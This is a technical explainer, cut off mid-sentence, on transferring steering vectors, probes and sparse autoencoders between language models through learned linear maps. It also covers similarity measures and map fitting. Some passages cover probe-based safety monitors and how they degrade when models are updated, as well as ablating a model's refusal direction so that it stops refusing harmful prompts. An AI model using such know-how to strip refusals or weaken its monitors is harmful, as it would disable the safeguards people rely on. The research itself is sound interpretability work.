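# Transferring steering and monitoring tools between language models through shared internal representations

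## Steering directions, probes, and why they cannot be copied between models

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, transforms them layer by layer, and converts the final ones into a prediction of the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, build tools that use the intermediate vectors. Some tools change the model's behaviour. For example, adding the right vector can make a chatbot refuse a request for a cake recipe. Others detect information, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a crime. Nearly all of these tools work only in the model they were built for. Transfer is the attempt to make a tool from one model (the source model) work in another (the target model) without rebuilding it from labelled examples.

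### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds its result back on. So every token has a running sum, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called it the residual stream. After layer ℓ it equals

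h = (token's starting vector) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer ℓ).

An activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one token. The number of entries in it, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 1,600 activations, one per token at each layer, so anyone building a tool has to choose which to use. Most people take the last token, because only there can the model draw on the whole prompt, and a layer in the middle or a bit later. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses layers at half or three quarters of the depth for most of its models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a layer at about 0.44 of the depth. Each tool is therefore tied to a model, a layer and a token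 position, and a vector is not much use even in its own model if the layer and position are missing.

### One direction, two uses

The simplest tool needs two piles of text, one where some concept is present and one where it is absent. Run both through the model, average the activations in each pile, and subtract:

d = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent).

To find a direction that controls refusal, Armstrong and colleagues average over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Individual instructions differ in topic, wording and length, but these differences mostly cancel in a large enough set, leaving the systematic differences between the two sets. If the harmful instructions also happen to be longer, d will include length too, and the calculation won't reveal this.

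Steering adds the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h → h + a·d.

The later layers then process the altered sum. The number a sets the strength, and a negative a reverses the direction. Researchers can remove a concept by subtracting the activation's component along d, which they call ablation. If d has length 1, this means h → h − (h·d)d.

The strength of the push needs a unit that accounts for scale, because activations vary greatly in size between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance of a coordinate within a class is about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a typical coordinate's standard deviation is more than 600 times as large in the Gemma model. A push strong enough to overwhelm the Llama model's activations would barely change the Gemma model's. Both groups therefore scale the push to the length of the receiving model's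 activations.

Probing leaves the activation alone and computes a score from it,

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … ,

usually with a constant added. A high score means that the concept is probably present, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.

The probe's weights w can simply be the direction d, but other weights often detect the concept better. Suppose the class means differ by 2 along each of two coordinates, but within each class the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 100, so the second is mostly noise. Fisher's discriminant, a classical method that Sadeghi and Becker use, divides each difference by that coordinate's variance when the coordinates vary independently, giving weights of 2 and 0.02. This probe almost ignores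 the second coordinate, but a steering vector that did the same would leave out half of the difference between the class means. The probe's weights and the steering direction can therefore differ even for the same concept in the same model, because a probe scores activations and a steering vector shifts them.

The third kind of tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction.

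### What goes wrong with a plain copy

The obvious obstacle is that models can differ in width. Activations have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so one cannot add a vector from the first to an activation of the second, or take their dot product.

Directions cannot be copied between models even when their activations have the same width. Qwen2.5-7B and the Gemma model both have 3,584 entries per activation, so a Gemma direction can be added to a Qwen activation. The sum is meaningless, though, because entry 512 in one model, for example, has no particular relation to entry 512 in the other.

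The reason lies in how transformers use the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices of learned weights. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The step that might have spoiled this is normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer works on it. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing models, contains a theorem that covers it. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and a rotation does not change a vector's length. Hence for any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one that only rotates or reflects,

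RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x).

The rotation passes through and one can undo it on the other side. (Models with the other common form, LayerNorm, convert to this one first.)

Two models can give the same answer to every prompt even though one's internal representations are a rotated version of the other's. In a simplified example with two coordinates, a concept has the direction (2, 0) in the first model. If the second model is rotated by a quarter turn, its direction for the same concept is (0, 2). The dot product of these directions is zero, so copying (2, 0) to the second model makes steering push along an unrelated direction and makes a probe score something unrelated. In high dimensions, nearly any rotation makes a copied vector about as good as a random one, because two random directions are almost perpendicular. At width 4,096, the cosine between them is typically around 1/64.

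Directions from two unrelated models also cannot be compared entry by entry. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that the cosine between two vectors is a well-defined angle only if both are in the same coordinate system. A low cosine between the two models' refusal directions, computed this way, is therefore not evidence that the models treat refusal differently.

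Accidents of training determine which of the infinitely many equivalent coordinate systems a model ends up with. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) lists the random starting weights and the shuffling of the data among the causes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, describes small transformers that share an architecture but have different random seeds as differing by what looks like a random rotation.

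In practice, the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. Large models have a few entries with values up to 20 times any other, which rotation symmetry alone would not produce. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes these outliers to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates entry by entry. The outliers do not make copying between models easier, because Adam applies the same rule to every entry and so gives no reason for two separately trained models to have outliers in the same entries.

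Steering vectors and probes can sometimes be copied between a model and its fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) starts from that model's weights and therefore from its coordinates. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector from a base model that works without conversion in a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. But the coordinates can drift during fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) finds that fine-tuning often degrades a probe that isn't refitted, while quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) rarely does.

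### Moving the tool with a map

Suppose two surveyors map the same town. One measures from the church, with the first axis pointing north, and the other measures from the station, with the axes aligned to the river. They record different coordinates for every building but the same distances between buildings. Anyone with both sets of coordinates for enough landmarks can work out how to convert one set to the other, then apply that conversion to a house that only the first surveyor visited.

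Transfer applies the same idea to language models. The landmarks are texts: run the same ones through both models and each text gives a pair of activations. The house is the tool. If the two models arrange concepts alike, a map learned from the pairs can convert a direction that exists so far only in the source. The map is usually a matrix M plus an offset b, chosen so that on the same text x

h_target(x) ≈ M·h_source(x) + b.

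M has one row for each entry of the target's activations and one column for each entry of the source's, which takes care of unequal widths. A steering direction needs only M. It is the difference between two means, and if both means go through the map the offset cancels:

(M·mean₁ + b) − (M·mean₀ + b) = M·(mean₁ − mean₀) = M·d.

Fitting a map between models does not require knowing which texts contain the concept. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on neutral text without concept labels. *PRISM* (2026), which moves directions from smaller models to larger ones in the same family, fits its map without any harmful requests.

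A fitting procedure returns a matrix for any two sets of vectors, related or not, and the matrix turns any source direction into some target direction. Whether that direction has any effect in the target model depends on how similar the two models' representations are. In the surveyors' case, everything agrees except position and orientation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims something close to this for language and vision models, whose representations it says agree approximately up to a rotation. A general linear map requires less similarity, since it may also stretch some directions and flatten others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes the similarity in terms of a universal space of features with a map into each model, so that a feature keeps its meaning in both. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models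 With Model Stitching* (2025) applies learned maps to both probes and steering vectors. A tool can also transfer between models that are only partly similar, because it needs them to correspond only along its own direction.

### What a transfer saves

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes the usual practice in steering, in which researchers extract a direction separately for each model from that model's own labelled data.

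The difficulty of copying probes between models is now an operational problem. Probes began as a way to diagnose what information a model's activations contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned them into safety monitors, which need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. According to Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, research by Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Shire and Kim study what happens when a company has set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and the underlying model then changes on a schedule the company did not choose.

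Transferring a direction saves more labelling when the labels are specific to each model. Refusal labels describe the prompts, so anyone who still has the 256 labelled instructions can run them through the new model and rebuild the direction there. Transfer therefore saves little labelling, and Armstrong and colleagues treat the transfer of a refusal direction mainly as evidence that two models share a mechanism. Labels for an "unknown" direction instead depend on each model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker ask each model 4,000 factual questions and judge six answers to each, or 24,000 judgements per model, and the labels from one model are wrong for the next. Transfer is most useful in cases like this, or when the original labelled data are private or lost and only the finished tool remains.

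### Native tools, transferred tools and recovery

A native tool is one built from the target's own labelled data. A transferred tool comes from a source model through a map. The natural test is to run both in the target and ask how much of the native tool's effect the transferred one reproduces. Armstrong and colleagues call this share recovery:

R = (E_transferred − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

where E is the measured effect and E₀ is its value with no tool at all. Say a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts when left alone, 85% under its native refusal direction and 65% under a transferred one. Then R = (65 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 60/80 = 75%. When the aim is to remove refusal, E is the drop in refusals on harmful prompts and the formula stays as it is.

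Subtracting the baseline matters most for probes, because a useless probe still has an AUROC of 0.50. If the native probe has an AUROC of 0.90, dividing the scores directly would credit a useless transferred probe with 56% of the native performance. Subtracting 0.50 from both scores first gives 0% for the useless probe and 0.34/0.40, or 85%, for a transferred probe at 0.84. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses the same scale for steering vectors swapped between sibling models, where a model scores 1 with its own vectors, 0 with none, and below 0 if the swapped vectors do harm. Values above 1 are also possible, because the native tool may not be the best possible one.

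The ratio R is unreliable when the native tool barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues score refusal on 64 harmless prompts. If a native direction raised refusal by only 4 percentage points, a different result on one prompt would move R by 39 points. They leave such targets out of the averages, and for a sentiment probe they report plain accuracy next to the native probe's. They also compare the two refusal directions at the same strength. Of five settings, they use the smallest at which the native direction makes the target refuse half of the harmless prompts. Otherwise, someone could raise R just by applying the transferred direction more strongly.

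R measures recovery relative to the native tool, so the raw numbers should be reported with it. If the native and transferred directions both raise refusal from 5% to 30%, R is 100%, but the model still answers 70% of the prompts it should refuse.

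## Measuring how alike two models' representations are, and what the scores leave open

Computing recovery requires a finished transfer and a native tool to compare it with. A check that takes less work is to first run the same texts through both models and score how alike their activations are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and nearest-neighbour overlap compare how the models arrange the texts, while model stitching runs one model's activations through the other's later layers. None of these measures tests the specific direction to be transferred, so two models can score well even if the target has nothing that corresponds to it.

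### Centred kernel alignment

The coordinates of two models are unrelated, but the relations between texts inside each model can still match. CKA compares these relations through dot products. Take m texts and one layer in each model, subtract each model's mean activation, and compute the dot product between every pair of texts. Each model now has an m × m table, K_A or K_B, with large entries where two texts lie in a similar direction from the mean. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long vector:

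CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖·‖K_B‖).

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if a model's activations are rotated or all multiplied by the same number, and the two models can have different widths.

Stretching one direction does change the CKA score. Suppose model A's activations have 100 independent coordinates with variance 1, and model B's are identical except that one coordinate is 100 times as large. A linear map converts either set into the other exactly, so every steering direction and probe could transfer without loss. Yet CKA is only about 0.10, because the stretched coordinate accounts for nearly all of K_B but only a hundredth of K_A.

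The opposite error matters more to someone planning a transfer. Say both models share a coordinate with variance 100, and each has one more coordinate with variance 1. The small coordinate carries the concept of interest in the source and something unrelated in the target. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although the concept has no counterpart in the target at all. CKA is dominated by whatever varies most across the chosen texts. The few outsized entries in large models' activations can swamp it in this way if they vary from text to text, and a concept that the texts barely touch hardly counts. (The same gap in the texts hurts the fitting of a map, where it is a lack of coverage.)

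CKA also has a chance level well above zero. Suppose someone shuffles one model's texts, so that its activation for a recipe is paired with the other model's activation for a news report. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score after such a shuffle:

average CKA = √(P_A·P_B) / (m − 1).

P is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. It equals 100 if the activations have equal variance in 100 directions and none elsewhere. Two models with P = 100 score 0.5 by chance on 201 texts and 0.05 on 2,001. With five texts, P can be as high as 4, so the chance level can reach 1. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.912 on the five reasoning problems that all of its models solved, but with so few problems, that score is very weak evidence that the models' representations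 are alike. A debiased version of CKA avoids this problem because it averages zero under shuffling.

Two models can score above the shuffled level without having learned anything in common. Usama and Chang also compared untrained networks with random weights, and these scored 0.864 with each other, against 0.612 for trained models. Untrained networks still receive the same words in the same order, which can be enough to make their tables similar. A score above the shuffled level therefore shows only that the two models respond to the same texts in related ways.

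### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The second measure compares which texts lie close together in each model, rather than comparing dot products. Each text has a list of its k nearest neighbours in each model, and its score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share. If four of ten neighbours match, the text scores 0.4. The overlap is the average score over all texts. The overlap expected by chance is k/(m − 1) for m texts, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts, regardless of the models' widths.

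The overlap compares only the lists of neighbours, so it can be perfect even if a text's neighbours are five times as far away in one model as in the other. The lists can also match within every topic while the two models arrange the topics differently. This is a serious limitation for steering, because a refusal direction depends on where harmful and harmless prompts lie relative to each other, which the overlap barely measures.

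The number of texts affects this measure too. Shi and colleagues computed the overlap between language and vision models on captioned images, with k = 10. The median fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer in a larger set and a match depends on finer distinctions. Relative to chance, however, the overlap rose from 2.3 times the chance level to about 14 times. For copies of one small language model trained from different seeds, the overlap hardly changed with the size of the set. Scores from sets of different sizes are comparable only if k is about the same share of the number of items.

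### Stitching

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe stitching, which connects the first few layers of one model to the later layers of another through a learned linear map with an offset. If the combined model performs well, the two representations are compatible at that point, up to the map. Huh and colleagues recount early experiments on image networks in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places and kept good performance. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

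Of the three measures, stitching is the closest to an actual transfer, because the target's own layers have to process the map's output. But stitching is scored by performance on a task, so a map can lose a concept entirely and still score well if the task doesn't depend on that concept. If the map is trained on the task's correct answers rather than the target's activations, it can also learn to produce whatever the later layers need to give those answers, and the score then overstates how similar the two representations are. Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other, since a map from a wide model to a narrow one can discard information that no return map can restore.

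### The Platonic hypothesis and its critics

Huh and colleagues are better known for the hypothesis in their title, that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption come from the same world, so a model that gets good at images and one that gets good at text have the same structure to learn. Each further task also rules out some representations, which leaves fewer for models that are good at many tasks.

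Huh and colleagues' evidence is mostly neighbour overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations. On Wikipedia images and captions, language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with vision models. With CKA, Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend", a remark quoted by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

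Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that raw scores rise with model size partly by construction. Wider models can have a higher chance level. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Between a model with 24 layers and one with 32 there are 768 pairs to choose from, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be higher than the highest of 100. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, take the best layer pair again after each shuffle, and set a threshold c that chance exceeds about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

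(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. These results led to a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, with little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

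Neighbour overlap is local and counts relations between inputs, while CKA is global and weighs the size of those relations. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. They linked all inputs by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything, and counted the links that two models share. This global comparison of relations also rose with capability after calibration. Then they discounted each shared link when the models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 1% mismatch removes about 63% of a link's weight, both the local and the global score fell to around 6% of their former level. A test that strict would lower any score, but the rise with capability also flattened, which is more telling. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related and much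 less on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both papers. About 88% of the tree links that two models share turn out to join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global test in *What Converges* mostly repeats the local one. Their objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the threshold. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layers with the largest participation ratio, and these layers set the threshold even if the best match lies elsewhere. When that chance level grows faster with model size than the best match does, calibration can remove or reverse a trend in the raw scores. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models:

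| Model family | Raw CKA | After calibrating the best layer pair |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This doesn't confirm the original hypothesis, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and in BLOOMZ, normalising the activations differently changed the mid-depth trend from 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right given how much the trend depends on preprocessing.

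Much of this dispute is irrelevant to transfer, because it concerns language models paired with vision or video models, and whether similarity grows with size. Someone moving a probe needs to know how similar one pair of language models is at two particular layers. The same procedure still applies, which means choosing the layers before looking at the scores, shuffling the texts to find the chance level, and keeping the texts and normalisation the same when comparing pairs.

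Bangachev and colleagues offer an account of what the models share that bears more directly on tools. In their statistical model, an input has a few attributes out of a large number, and its representation is

h(x) ≈ Σ (strength of the attribute)·(direction of the attribute) + noise,

where the sum runs over the attributes that x has. Which attributes those are depends only on the input, so all models have that in common. The strengths and directions belong to each model. Two inputs with many attributes in common end up close together in any model with little noise, while exact distances vary with the strengths, so the account explains why neighbours agree better than distances. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on many models and found that the sparse features were typically more alike across models than the representations they came from. Alignment was also higher for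 common English words than for rare ones, as one would expect if models have a noisier estimate of words they saw less often. Subtracting the mean and normalising the length raised it consistently.

This is encouraging for transfer, because a steering direction or a probe usually targets something like an attribute. But two models can have the same attributes without any linear map that matches all their directions. A model with more attributes than dimensions has to use overlapping directions for some of them. Suppose the source has two dimensions and three attributes, and the third attribute's direction is the sum of the other two. Every linear map preserves that sum, so if the target's third direction isn't the sum of its first two, no linear map gets all three right.

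### Why a linear map might exist at all

There is a mathematical argument for a linear map, and it starts at the output. A language model's last layer produces a final state h(x), and an output head with one vector u for each token turns it into probabilities. The score of token t is u_t·h(x), and a softmax converts the scores so that, for any two tokens t and s,

log p(t | x) − log p(s | x) = (u_t − u_s)·h(x).

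Now take two models of width n with the same vocabulary, and suppose they assign the same probabilities after every text. The left side is then equal in both, so the right side is too. Choose n pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix U in the first model and U′ in the second. For every text,

U·h(x) = U′·h′(x), and therefore h′(x) = (U′)⁻¹U·h(x).

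One invertible matrix converts every final state of the first model into the corresponding state of the second. Cross-entropy training might produce this relationship, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, credit the general result, called linear identifiability, to Roeder and colleagues (2020) and note that it is guaranteed only when architectures, objectives and data distributions match.

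Outputs alone determine a representation h at best up to an invertible linear map because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a model can replace h with Vh, for any invertible V, and undo the change in its head. V may stretch one direction a hundredfold, as in the example where CKA was 0.10. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* makes the stronger claim that models agree up to a rotation, so something in training has to account for that agreement. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is one candidate. Shi and colleagues trained many linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Without a penalty or some other constraint, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances, neighbours or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, they agreed reliably once each run had at least 4,096 examples. Several of the theory's predictions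 failed in image networks, which it does not cover.

Real language models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly, because they learn from different data and never exactly match the true distribution. Even two models that come close to it can break the theorem's equations, which use log-probabilities. If one model gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the probabilities differ by less than a millionth, but their logarithms differ by 6.9. Models from different developers also often have different tokenizers, so only the tokens they share can be used to match rows. If the models have different widths, no invertible matrix can map between their representations, and the wider model may hold information that the narrower one has too few dimensions to represent.

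The larger limitation for transferring tools is that the proof covers only the final state, while most tools use earlier layers. Two models can reach the same output through different intermediate computations, and the proof does not rule this out.

### From similarity to control

Gorbett and Jana tested the final state by fitting a linear map with an offset from one model's last hidden states to another's, using 4,000 training examples, and passing the mapped states to the second model's unchanged output head. Where the tokenizers split a text differently, they matched tokens by the position of their last character. The combined models then answered 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with four answer options per question. The table gives the percentage correct.

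| Layers from | Own head | Qwen2.5-7B head | Llama3-8B head | Llama3.2-1B head | Gemma3-270M head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | – | 68 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama3-8B | 58 | 48 | – | 58 | 49 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42 | 28 | 36 | – | not tested |
| Gemma3-270M | 22 | 21 | 20 | not tested | – |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise that strong-to-weak transfer works better than weak-to-strong. Much of this difference arises because the score follows the model that supplies the layers, which does all the computation before the head picks a letter. The losses are uneven, but with 100 questions a gap of a few points could be due to chance. Choosing among four letters is also an easy test of a map. When the combined models had to write free text, only some pairs produced coherent answers. Across 34 pairs, quality correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers split text into the same tokens,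 and source models below 4 billion parameters did worse.

A layer-by-layer analysis in the same work found that linear alignment fails almost entirely in early and middle layers and appears only in the last one or two. Gorbett and Jana infer that the models share an output space rather than a way of reasoning. That would make most tools hard to transfer. However, an output head normally receives only final states, so a useful map between two middle layers could exist even if middle-layer states don't produce sensible text through that head.

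Usama and Chang report an apparently opposite result. They tested 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and split each model at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. Both findings can be true, because Gorbett and Jana fit a map that can undo stretching between representations, while CKA fits no map and any stretching lowers the score. A low CKA in late layers is therefore a poor reason to give up on a transfer there, and a high CKA in earlier layers doesn't show that a map will transfer the tool.

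In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether a second model would. It was right about the second model 66% of the time. But deleting the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that the models carry it without using it.

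This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because always guessing the more common outcome is already right 62.9% of the time. The transferred probe had therefore detected only a faint signal, and removing that signal should not be expected to change much. The method section also doesn't explain how a probe built for a model of one width is applied to a model of another. Correctness is an odd property to test, since a model may carry a signal that an answer is likely to be wrong without using it to choose the answer. The paper's more general point has firmer support from a proof it cites by Braun and colleagues (2025), which shows that similarity of representations can be completely unrelated to similarity of function.

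A direction can transfer for monitoring but not for steering even within a single model, where a faulty map between models can't be the cause. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines a direction for authority that bears on whether a model follows its prompt or its own knowledge. The direction taken from facts about states separated the cases almost perfectly when tested on facts about countries, and vice versa, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But adding the transferred direction at any of the model's 28 layers had a negligible effect on which source the model followed. Evidence that a concept is readable in the target model can therefore justify trying a probe there, but a steering direction needs to be tested separately, by applying it and measuring the change in behaviour.

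In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a related philosophical argument. Alignment scores record that internal states vary together with the inputs, but what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it, which a correlation cannot establish. Researchers can test this causal role directly, sometimes with positive results. *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, finds features that have similar effects on the output in four different models.

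Two subspaces can play the same causal role even when their vectors for individual items don't match. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies a model that learned addition in two languages without any examples linking them. The subspaces holding the answers had an overlap of 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces, and deleting the subspace found in one language destroyed addition in the other. But the vectors for the same answer pointed in different directions in the two languages. Addition determines how the numbers relate to each other, but not which vector represents which number. Someone who matched the two subspaces and then copied over the direction for "seven" could therefore steer the model toward a different number.

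## Fitting a map between two models' activations

An ordinary regression fits the map from the source model's activations to the target's. Most of the decisions that affect the map come before the regression: which token positions to pair, which layers to use, and how to scale the vectors. (Which texts to use is a separate question.) The main remaining choice is how flexible the map should be. It might only rotate the vectors, or it might also stretch them or transform them nonlinearly.

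### Pairing texts and tokens

To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same texts and store the activations. Armstrong and colleagues use 5,400 questions for their general-purpose maps, 600 from each of nine domains. Number formats can cause problems at this step. Gemma-3 cannot run in float16, one of the two common 16-bit formats, so *SharedSAE* runs its models in bfloat16, the other one, and stores the activations in 32 bits.

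The simplest way to pair activations is to take them at the last token of each text. This gives one pair per text, however the two tokenizers split it. Armstrong and colleagues do this. For refusal, they put each prompt into each model's own chat template, so the two models read the same instruction with slightly different text around it.

A tool that works on every token needs pairs of activations from within the text, but the two models' tokenizers may split that text differently. One may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, step through both token sequences together to find the shortest windows that spell the same text. They keep only the activation at the last token of each window, so "1989" in one model is paired with "9" in the other, because both models have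 read the whole number at that point. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gets much the same pairs by keeping only the positions where both tokenizers end a token.

Gorbett and Jana use a looser rule. They pair each source token with the target token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end. If the source tokenizer splits "1989" into "198" and "9", the rule pairs "198" with the target's "1989", whose activation reflects a digit that the source model has not yet processed. The rule keeps more pairs, but some are slightly wrong.

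Window matching seldom fails on English. *SharedSAE* extends it to four models at once, and all nine failures it lists came from windows that grew past the maximum length. Seven were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where a tokenizer can cut a character into several tokens and an incomplete character matches nothing. The other two involved 17-digit strings in document identifiers. Anyone transferring a tool for use in such languages should count how many tokens remain after pairing.

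*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by pooling, taking the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens of a text to get one vector per text. This worked better than averaging for the paper's best map, but the paper compared the two on neurons inside the layers, not on the residual stream. Taking the maximum and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the maximum (1, 1), which becomes (0, 1.41) when rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the activations first gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose maximum is (0.71, 0.71). So even if one model's residual stream is an exact rotation of the other's, a rotation won't line up their pooled vectors. It would line up their averaged vectors or their activations at a single token.

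### Choosing layers and scaling the activations

Models have different numbers of layers, so most people match layers by relative depth. For example, half depth is layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) supports this practice. It compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that a prompt's neighbours in activation space were similar at corresponding depths of different models but changed with depth within a single model.

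That makes relative depth a good first guess for the map, but the tool also has to work at the layer it is moved to. Armstrong and colleagues tested each target's own refusal direction at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction could make the model refuse every harmless prompt at a quarter and at half depth, but only 6% of them at three quarters. In Qwen2.5-72B, it had no effect at a quarter or half depth but made the model refuse every prompt at three quarters, so they moved the whole experiment for that model to the deeper layer. This check needs labelled data in the target, so someone without any would have to try the transferred tool at several layers.

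The next steps are centring and scaling. Centring subtracts each model's mean activation, so that the regression has to explain only how texts differ from one another. Armstrong and colleagues first divide each activation by its length, which stops a few long vectors from dominating the fit. This scaling made almost no difference to the map's accuracy, but it can greatly affect how well the tool works. After they removed the native refusal direction from Phi-3-mini, the model still refused 13% of harmful prompts when they had computed the direction from raw activations, and 81% when they had computed it from unit-length ones. The transferred directions, which came from maps between unit-length activations, failed in Phi-3-mini in the same way.

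### Ridge regression and the Procrustes map

Stack the centred source activations as the rows of a matrix X and the centred target activations as the rows of Y, so that row i of each comes from the same text (or the same token). Ridge regression finds the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖yᵢ − M·xᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of M's squared entries and λ is a penalty that the user sets. The solution is

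M = YᵀX·(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, with the offset b = mean_target − M·mean_source.

The regression needs a penalty because the map has so many entries. With a source of width 4,096, it has to find 4,096 weights for every entry of the target's activation, and 5,400 texts are barely enough to determine them. With fewer texts than weights, infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression gives a unique solution by shrinking the weights. Along each principal direction of the source data, it keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the unpenalised solution, where s is the sum of the data's squared values along that direction. At λ = 1, it keeps 99% where s = 99 and only 20% where s = 0.25. It therefore nearly erases directions along which the texts hardly vary, which is how a lack of coverage damages a transferred tool.

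To set λ, Armstrong and colleagues try 11 values between 0.001 and 100 and choose the one with the lowest leave-one-out error, which is the error on each text of a map fitted to all the others. For each λ, a single fit to all 5,400 texts is enough to calculate these errors. If eᵢ is the error on text i under that fit, the error with text i left out is eᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ), where H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. A good λ depends on the size of the activations, so a value found for one pair of models needs rescaling before it is used for another.

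The orthogonal Procrustes map minimises the same squared error without the penalty, but M may only rotate or reflect. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

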